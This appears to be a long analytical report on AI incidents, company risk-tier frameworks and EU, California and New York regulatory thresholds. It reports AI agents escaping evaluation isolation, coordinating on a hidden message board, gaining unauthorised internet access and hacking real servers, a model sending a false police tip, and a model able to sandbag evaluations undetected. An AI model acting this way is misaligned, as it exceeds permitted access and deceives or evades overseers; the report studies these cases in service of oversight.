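OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an improvised message board but let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server after an outage, incidentally erasing the board, and then restarted the evaluations. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that outage did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

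AFP published *Has AI become too powerful to control?* (2026) three days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement. "Powerful" fairly describes agents that can find unknown flaws in well-defended servers, but it doesn't cover the reduced safeguards, the shared message board or the alert in June, all of which OpenAI could have changed without making the model less capable.

### A theft that used the victim's own AI

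On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, by far the largest financial loss of the five cases. *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (Slashdot, 2026) summarises the company's account, in which the hackers gained access over several months using fake job interviews, a doctored piece of developer software and Binance's own AI tools. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) also mentions an employee's compromised computer. Binance says it has since replenished 98% of the affected assets.

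It's unclear how much of the loss to attribute to AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. A thief would value such a tool more for its access to a company's internal systems than for its capability.

### Chatbots with many users

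Chatbots can also do harm by giving wrong answers. In October 2026 researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting in the American midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

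Claude did worst even though Anthropic's best model was near the top of Epoch AI's capability index at the time. Anthropic disputes the result and told McQue (2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*) that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. A chatbot's answers about deadlines may also depend more on whether it looks them up than on how well it reasons.

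Newer chatbots seem to make fewer errors of this kind. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate in a 2024 test. One answer, from Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. The two tests used different questions and methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Wide use can also offset the improvement. According to a survey that McQue cites, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them. If ten million people each asked one question about voting and the 5.9% rate held, 590,000 of them would get a potentially misleading answer. The test did not measure how many people would lose their vote as a result.

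The most serious allegations concern Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters or companions. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. The company agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases, so no court decided in those cases whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. The company announced bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

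### Comparing harm with capability

| | Skill involved | Autonomy and access | Reach | What failed | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Filling in a form | Acted alone on live websites | One police department | Incomplete instructions, slow detection | A spam entry in police records |
| Hugging Face break-in | Finding and combining unknown security flaws | Acted alone for days, with internet access it should not have had | Servers of several companies | Isolation of the agents, response to an alert | Limited private data taken |
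| Binance theft | Unclear for the AI tool | Hijacked by people, inside the company's systems | One exchange and its customers | Security of staff computers and internal tools | $6.34 billion stolen |
| Character.AI lawsuits | Holding a conversation | Replied to messages | Millions of users, including minors | Protection of minors, according to the families | Deaths, with the cause in dispute |
| Wrong voting information | Looking up dates and rules | Replied to messages | Perhaps a fifth of American adults | Accuracy | Potentially misleading answers, with no count of lost votes |

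Recorded harm doesn't rise with skill in this table. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because there are only five cases and they are prominent partly because they are unusual. But they do suggest that a system can contribute to serious harm without being highly capable.

One of the five cases still required a capable model. Haiku 4.5 would probably not have broken into Hugging Face with the same internet access, though a more capable model could easily have sent the false tip. Greater capability therefore makes new kinds of harm possible, but the amount of harm in these cases seems to have depended more on what the system could access and who relied on it.

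### How incident databases define and grade harm

Incident databases cover far more cases. The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Under the definitions it published in 2024, an *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD distinguishes several grades:

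- An *AI hazard* could plausibly lead to an incident but hasn't yet.
- An *AI incident* has caused actual harm.
- A *serious AI incident* involves a death or comparably grave harm, such as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

The false tip would probably count as a hazard, and so would the wrong voting information unless somebody lost their vote because of it. The Hugging Face break-in, which needed the most skill of these cases, fits the definition of an incident, the middle level of the scale. The Binance theft looks like a serious incident because the definition includes indirect causes. The deaths do too, if the families are right about Character.AI.

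The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, takes submissions from anyone, and editors review them. It accepts alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems, so an entry may be an unproven allegation. Its basic definition of an incident doesn't grade severity, but researchers at Georgetown University wrote a classification for it that separates tangible harm from near misses. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Many more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI became more dangerous.

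Neither definition includes the system's capability. To relate harm to capability, a researcher would have to identify the model involved in each incident, which companies don't always disclose, and then look up its score. A simple count of incidents would also give the false tip the same weight as a theft of $6.34 billion.

### Incidents per use

A model that people use a billion times will probably appear in more incidents than one they use a thousand times, even if it is safer. A fair comparison needs the number of uses, which the databases don't have. Company reports sometimes include that number, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much it matters.

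Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each case, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have gone online, a rate of one per 47,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth and searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, without finding any other case as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one per 120 million.

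The two rates describe almost the same incidents but differ by a factor of about 2,500. The first is more relevant to someone planning hacking evaluations, and the second to someone who wants to know how often such incidents happen across Anthropic's work. Neither is a good estimate for customers, who use the models for other purposes and with the usual safeguards on. By contrast, in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs affected real people or organisations, but those runs all came from a single risky set-up.

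### Which incidents become public

Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed some relevant transcripts. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results will look worse than one that never checks, so a low number of reported incidents can indicate poor monitoring.

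Victims can't always report harm from AI systems, because they may not know that one was involved. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records and didn't know that an AI had written it. A job applicant rejected by a faulty filter may never learn that a computer made the decision. Incident counts probably miss a lot of this kind of harm, where a simple system does a little damage to each of many people.

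METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reports that the White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents. This requirement should improve the record of hacking, but it may do little to improve the record of wrong voting information or harm to a vulnerable teenager, which aren't security incidents in the usual sense.

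### Disputed causes

Even a well-documented incident may not have a clear cause. OpenAI lists several causes of the Hugging Face break-in, including tasks that the agents could not solve but would not abandon, and training that had rewarded complex cheating. The independent investigation that Greenblatt describes mainly covered one week of activity. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well the safeguards had worked, so outsiders know much more about what the agents did than about why nobody stopped them.

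How much AI contributed to the Binance theft depends on what would have happened without it. The AI tool added nothing to the loss if the thieves would have succeeded anyway, but it was necessary for the whole $6.34 billion if they had no other way in. Researchers make the same comparison when they measure uplift, but nobody can rerun the theft without the tool.

Chatbot errors need a baseline too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such results should be compared with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's wrong answer about a voting deadline counts as a harm from AI only if the voter would otherwise have found the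 right one.

### Whether past incidents predict the worst harm

People who expect the worst harm from the most capable systems have a good reply to all of this, which is that past incidents are a poor guide to catastrophes. One reason is statistical. If disasters happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

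The chance of seeing no disasters in $T$ years, at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. Four years without a disaster, roughly the time since ChatGPT's launch, would therefore rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year at the usual 95% level. One disaster every ten years would be a terrible rate, but there would still be about a two-thirds chance of seeing none in four years.

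Rare, very large losses also dominate the total. Suppose a database contains 999 incidents that cost $10,000 each, and a $6.34 billion theft follows. The average loss rises from $10,000 to more than $6 million, and the theft accounts for 99.8% of all losses. A forecast of the next year's losses based on the earlier record would have been far too low.

Systems have also changed. Older models could not have found and combined unknown flaws as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, so their record contains no information about what happens when a model can. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The damage may also have been limited because the agents were only trying to pass a test. Agents with the same skills and access but a more destructive aim could have done much more harm.

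This is a convincing reason not to treat a mild record as proof of safety. It is a weaker reason to worry only about the most capable systems, since the thefts, false information and alleged deaths in the record matter whether or not a catastrophe follows. The argument also needs support beyond incident counts, because a lack of data about catastrophes fits either a very low risk or a high one.

Near misses can provide some of that support, because researchers can replay them. Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its four incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still attacked. Anthropic says that in all four incidents a single copy of Claude kept to its assigned exercise and never tried to hide its actions. It considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack.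 That seems plausible for break-ins, but Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip without any instruction to attack or deceive anyone.

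## Company documents: risk tiers and decisions to restrict a model

Incident reports come too late for a developer who has to decide whether to release a new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make that decision under their own published safety frameworks. Each framework covers a few kinds of catastrophic harm and sets capability thresholds for each kind, along with the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. A model can be in the top tier for hacking and below the lowest tier for biology. The frameworks don't give models an overall grade, though journalists often write as if they did.

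### Three frameworks side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers. *High* capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and *Critical* capability creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm here means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, some lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons.

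| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | Lower: significantly helps people with basic training. Higher: replaces the scarce specialists needed for new weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm, with a tracked level below |
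| Hacking | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: does so against many very well-defended ones | No threshold | Helps enough with major attacks to add severe harm |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Exploratory: substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Speeding up AI research | High: like a good assistant for every researcher. Critical: makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Replaces all the company's researchers, or doubles the rate of progress | Speeds up progress "substantially", with a higher level for automating any research team |
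| Escaping human control | Under study | Could plausibly carry out sabotage in a high-stakes role | Could get around basic oversight (tracked level) |

The companies disagree about which harms need a threshold. Anthropic has none for hacking, although it restricts its Mythos models partly because of their hacking ability. OpenAI has none for persuasion, which it handles through its usage rules and its instructions for models.

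They also set similar thresholds at different levels. A model that tripled the speed of a company's AI research progress, but wasn't better than human researchers, would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical one. It would reach Google DeepMind's lower research level only if tripling counts as "substantially". Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, is more demanding than it may sound, because it means fitting two years of progress into one. A measure of AI progress that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

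OpenAI's evidence comes from tests designed to bring out the most a model can do. Google DeepMind gives models tools and extra computation in "early warning evaluations", and sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with arguments for its conclusions.

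The safeguards differ too. OpenAI requires them before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for the model's weights at each threshold. For the lower biology threshold, Anthropic commits to using filters, vetting users who need exemptions, and continually searching for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

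### Astra's tier for hacking

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that tier. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human intervention.
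- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In experts' tests, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

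This is strong evidence that Astra can break into some very well-defended software by itself. The claim that it can do so in "many" critical systems is partly an extrapolation, because these examples cover browsers and an operating system rather than systems such as power stations.

The tier describes what Astra can do, not how much harm OpenAI expects from it, so a model can move up a tier without becoming riskier to release. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and Sol refused 59%, so almost five times as many got past Sol. If real attackers succeeded as often as the testers, and nothing else changed, Astra would be expected to cause more harm than Sol only if each request that got through did about five times as much damage on average. This is only a rough estimate, because real attackers may be more or less persistent than the testers and OpenAI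 has other filters.

The headline of the Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026) calls Astra "so capable", but the text describes the hacking ability correctly. However, the report implies that a model must meet both conditions to reach the tier, when either is enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) calls Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk, although the tier measures capability rather than risk. OpenAI thought the remaining risk was low enough to release Astra widely two days after announcing its tier.

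OpenAI caused part of the confusion, since "Critical" sounds like a level of danger. The company has also changed how its labels affect release decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it would release nothing above "medium risk". In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

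It's also debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework. Under the 2025 text, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that year, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026 the company paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face break-in and commits the company to revising the framework. These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they amounted to the promised halt, because OpenAI was writing the requirements while applying them.

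### One model under two names

Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. According to a photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), the company had deemed the model "too dangerous to release". Less than three months after that decision, Anthropic released a version of it to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

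Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as an upgrade to the restricted preview, and Fable 5 as the same underlying model with more safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Since the model had not become weaker, "too dangerous to release" had meant too dangerous with the safeguards available at the time.

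The November versions follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2 and show that they work on cybersecurity or biomedical research. Fable 5.2's record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index is a good guide to both models' general ability, but not to the difference in their harm potential.

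It isn't obvious which of the two could do more harm. Mythos has fewer safeguards, but far more people can try to misuse Fable.

Safeguards can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%, while still blocking work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve both medicine and weapons. The change was meant to let harmless questions through, so the danger may have barely risen, but any increase would not have changed the model's capability score.

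Hidden safeguards would lead outside testers to mistake deliberately weakened answers for the limit of a model's ability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Anthropic planned to secretly weaken Fable 5's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, but dropped the plan within 48 hours after an angry reaction.

Restricted releases are older than these frameworks. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it worried that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released progressively larger versions and published the full one that November. Many journalists called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" as well, although it was far weaker than today's free chatbots.

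### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's lower biology threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, from designing a weapon to deploying it.

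The thresholds involve different users as well as different weapons. The laboratory trial with novices is relevant to the lower threshold, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model could replace a top specialist.

gentic.news reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to have met the lower threshold but not the higher one, and applied protections for both anyway. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

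A verdict of "not crossed" doesn't show whether a model is just short of the threshold or nowhere near it. gentic.news argues that a threshold with no warning levels below it biases companies towards that verdict. This is plausible, because nobody can safely test whether a model could help create a new plague, so the evidence that a model has crossed the threshold will nearly always be incomplete. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds could help. However, the company may move an alert threshold if a model sets it off and the company decides the model is still far from the critical level.

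The definition can also change. Anthropic revised its higher threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, to more closely match the threat it was worried about. That may well be an improvement, but verdicts from before and after the change are based on slightly different criteria.

### Labels for models that might be dangerous

OpenAI began treating Astra as possibly Critical 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical. In 2025, Anthropic similarly gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections without being sure that the model needed them.

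Precaution of this kind makes sense when a mistake would be very costly. If $C$ is the cost of extra safeguards, $D$ is the damage they would prevent if the model is dangerous, and $p$ is the probability that it is, the safeguards are worth having when

$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

If, hypothetically, safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent $100 billion in damage, they are worth their cost when the probability of that damage is above 0.1%. A company could therefore sensibly put a model in the top tier when it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the model belongs there, so the tier doesn't prove what the model can do.

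It has also become harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that such decisions required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the threshold didn't require one.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on evaluations, makes this worse. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without the company's monitors noticing when it was told to. That doesn't show that Astra would do so without instructions, but it makes a verdict of "not crossed" less reliable. Sandbagging doesn't affect OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical, because that finding rests on Astra's successes.

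### Thresholds without numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

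OpenAI's framework is a partial exception, because it defines severe harm with numbers but doesn't set a maximum probability for it. A complete limit would be something like "at most a one in 10,000 chance each year that people use our model to kill 1,000 or more". Without such a limit, two honest executives could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

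The companies argue that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic expects its recommendations to become more specific over time. This is a reasonable defence against demands for an exact figure, but it doesn't explain why companies can't publish a rough limit and the range of their estimates. Publishing these would at least show outsiders when the limit changes.

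The scores should be treated with some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, and some of the scoring was subjective. The assessment also predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. But the most useful finding doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Much of the shortfall isn't due to the limits of the science, since a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

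### Companies as their own graders

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. Google DeepMind has added a section on governance to its framework. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls this section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

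Each company grades a product that it hopes to sell, though it also knows that product better than anyone else. Self-grading isn't always lenient, since OpenAI gave its own flagship the highest available risk tier, which delayed the release. But outsiders rarely see the evidence for these decisions, so they can't tell how often a company has found reasons to avoid a higher tier.

Some company commitments also depend on what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company now says it can't promise this unconditionally, because if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still commits to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research and a clear lead over competitors. Google DeepMind may also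 accept weaker security if other companies' similar models have weaker security.

The argument has some force, since one company's pause does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next week. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk against their competitors could lower their standards together. If one company relaxes a safeguard because of a rival, the rival can cite that decision when relaxing its own. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the Risk Report when such comparisons play a major role in a decision.

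Outside assessors have a limited role. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and also omits a lot of important information. The trust can also ask for a review. A model could therefore cross both biology thresholds without Anthropic having to commission one. The terms of a review are fairly good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see an almost complete report, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. But they review Anthropic's case and can't block a release. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Their tests could reveal abilities that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

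### The staff warnings of November 2026

The employees who told Mills that unreleased models were "too powerful" to release had seen evidence that outsiders hadn't. Morales (2026), in *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, adds one source's claim that these models could trick human testers. That claim is testimony about tests rather than a published measurement. Neither it nor the public signs Mills listed (the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the Hugging Face break-in) show which risk tier any unreleased model belongs in.

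The testimony still deserves weight, because more than two dozen people contributed to Mills's report and some of them may have watched the models fail in ways that no benchmark covers. If models can trick their testers, the companies' tiers are also less reliable than they look. But "too powerful" could refer to hacking, biology, AI research or escape from human control, and each would need different safeguards. Anthropic's policy gives at least 200 employees its complete Risk Reports and lets staff report violations anonymously. Those employees are well placed to name the threshold they think a model has crossed, which would inform the public much more than calling it "powerful".

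## Legal categories: compute, generality, capability and reach as criteria

Companies write their own risk tiers and can revise them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A law has to use the same categories for every company, preferably based on facts that an official can check. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The Act's most demanding category combines risk and capability, because a general-purpose model can get the legal label "with systemic risk" purely because of its capabilities.

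### How the EU AI Act sorts uses and models

A system's category depends mainly on its use. The Act bans a few practices, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to be transparent and leaves the rest alone. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring and lending. These criteria make a simple program that screens job applications high-risk, but not a superhuman chess engine.

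For models, the Act relies on three definitions:

- A *general-purpose AI model* displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many systems or applications.
- *High-impact capabilities* are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
- *Systemic risk* is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

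Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission can also place a model in the category by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include its number of users. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

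On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents.

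According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems. It delayed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to August 2028. The law also added two prohibitions, but it did not roll back any rules already in force, including those for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The EU can therefore fine the developer of a very capable model under the Act, but a company with an unfair hiring program doesn't yet face most of the duties for high-risk systems.

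### Compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 17 trillion tokens it would need $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ and cross the threshold, although two models that close would probably be hard to tell apart in use.

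The European Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. A model counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that this test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however much compute its training took, while a model below the figure may qualify if it is general enough. The draft guidelines had set the figure at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

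The guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. According to another law firm, Slaughter and May, such a company may become the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations instead. This threshold is also only a guide, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards and greatly increase its harm potential.

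California and New York also use compute, but combine it with company size. California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
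| Company size | Not part of the test | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Originally $100 million spent on training compute, replaced by a revenue test like California's |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes, based on its capabilities or impact | No, unless the law changes | No, unless the law changes |

A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would therefore be presumed to fall in the EU's top category but would be outside both state laws. California defines the danger more concretely than the EU does, as a "catastrophic risk" that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition affects what developers must assess and report, but not which models the law covers. The heaviest duties also depend on a developer's revenue, so a company with low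 revenue could avoid them however dangerous its model is.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for using compute as a criterion. They argue that it correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommend using it to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. A regulator can't test a model before it exists, but a company planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips has a good idea of how much compute it will use. A high threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford to cross it.

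The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that these "unidimensional" thresholds depart from the Act's original approach, which focused on systems in context and did not depend on a particular technology.

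Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this criticism but still consider compute the best available proxy before release. Heim is one of the authors, so this isn't an independent confirmation of the 2024 argument. They describe several ways in which the link between compute and capability has weakened:

- Developers find more efficient training methods. If efficiency triples every year, a model that took $10^{25}$ FLOP needs only about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ two years later.
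- Models can improve their answers by using more computation after training, when they respond to a user.
- A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called *distillation*. The small model then benefits from compute that somebody spent elsewhere.

These changes would justify lowering the threshold if the aim were to catch every model with a given level of ability. Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising it to $10^{26}$, California's threshold, because they think $10^{25}$ covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator's staff to examine. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate it increases tenfold in about a year and a half, so even a higher threshold would soon need another review.

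Their advice makes sense if the regulator's main problem is a lack of time, but less so if the main worry is a particular dangerous ability, because models with that ability get cheaper to train every year. A model that could help a novice make a weapon doesn't become safer when 20 better models exist. Erben and colleagues point out that society may develop defences in the meantime, but a compute threshold can't show whether it has.

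The compute figures that companies report also have to be accurate. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies calculate compute twice, once from the model's size and the amount of training data, and once from the chips used. Suppose a company runs 16,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second and busy 40% of the time. The total is about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the model size and amount of data it reports imply only $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, officials have a reason to question the figures. In November 2026, several organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties still depended on companies' own declarations, Uuk reports. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about both compute and test results.

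### Measuring generality

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to apply the Act's categories to models. The studies give their authors' views and are not Commission policy. One of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. Three others propose measures of generality, capability and reach.

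Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, try to measure "significant generality" directly. They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and choose four domains that they consider most relevant:

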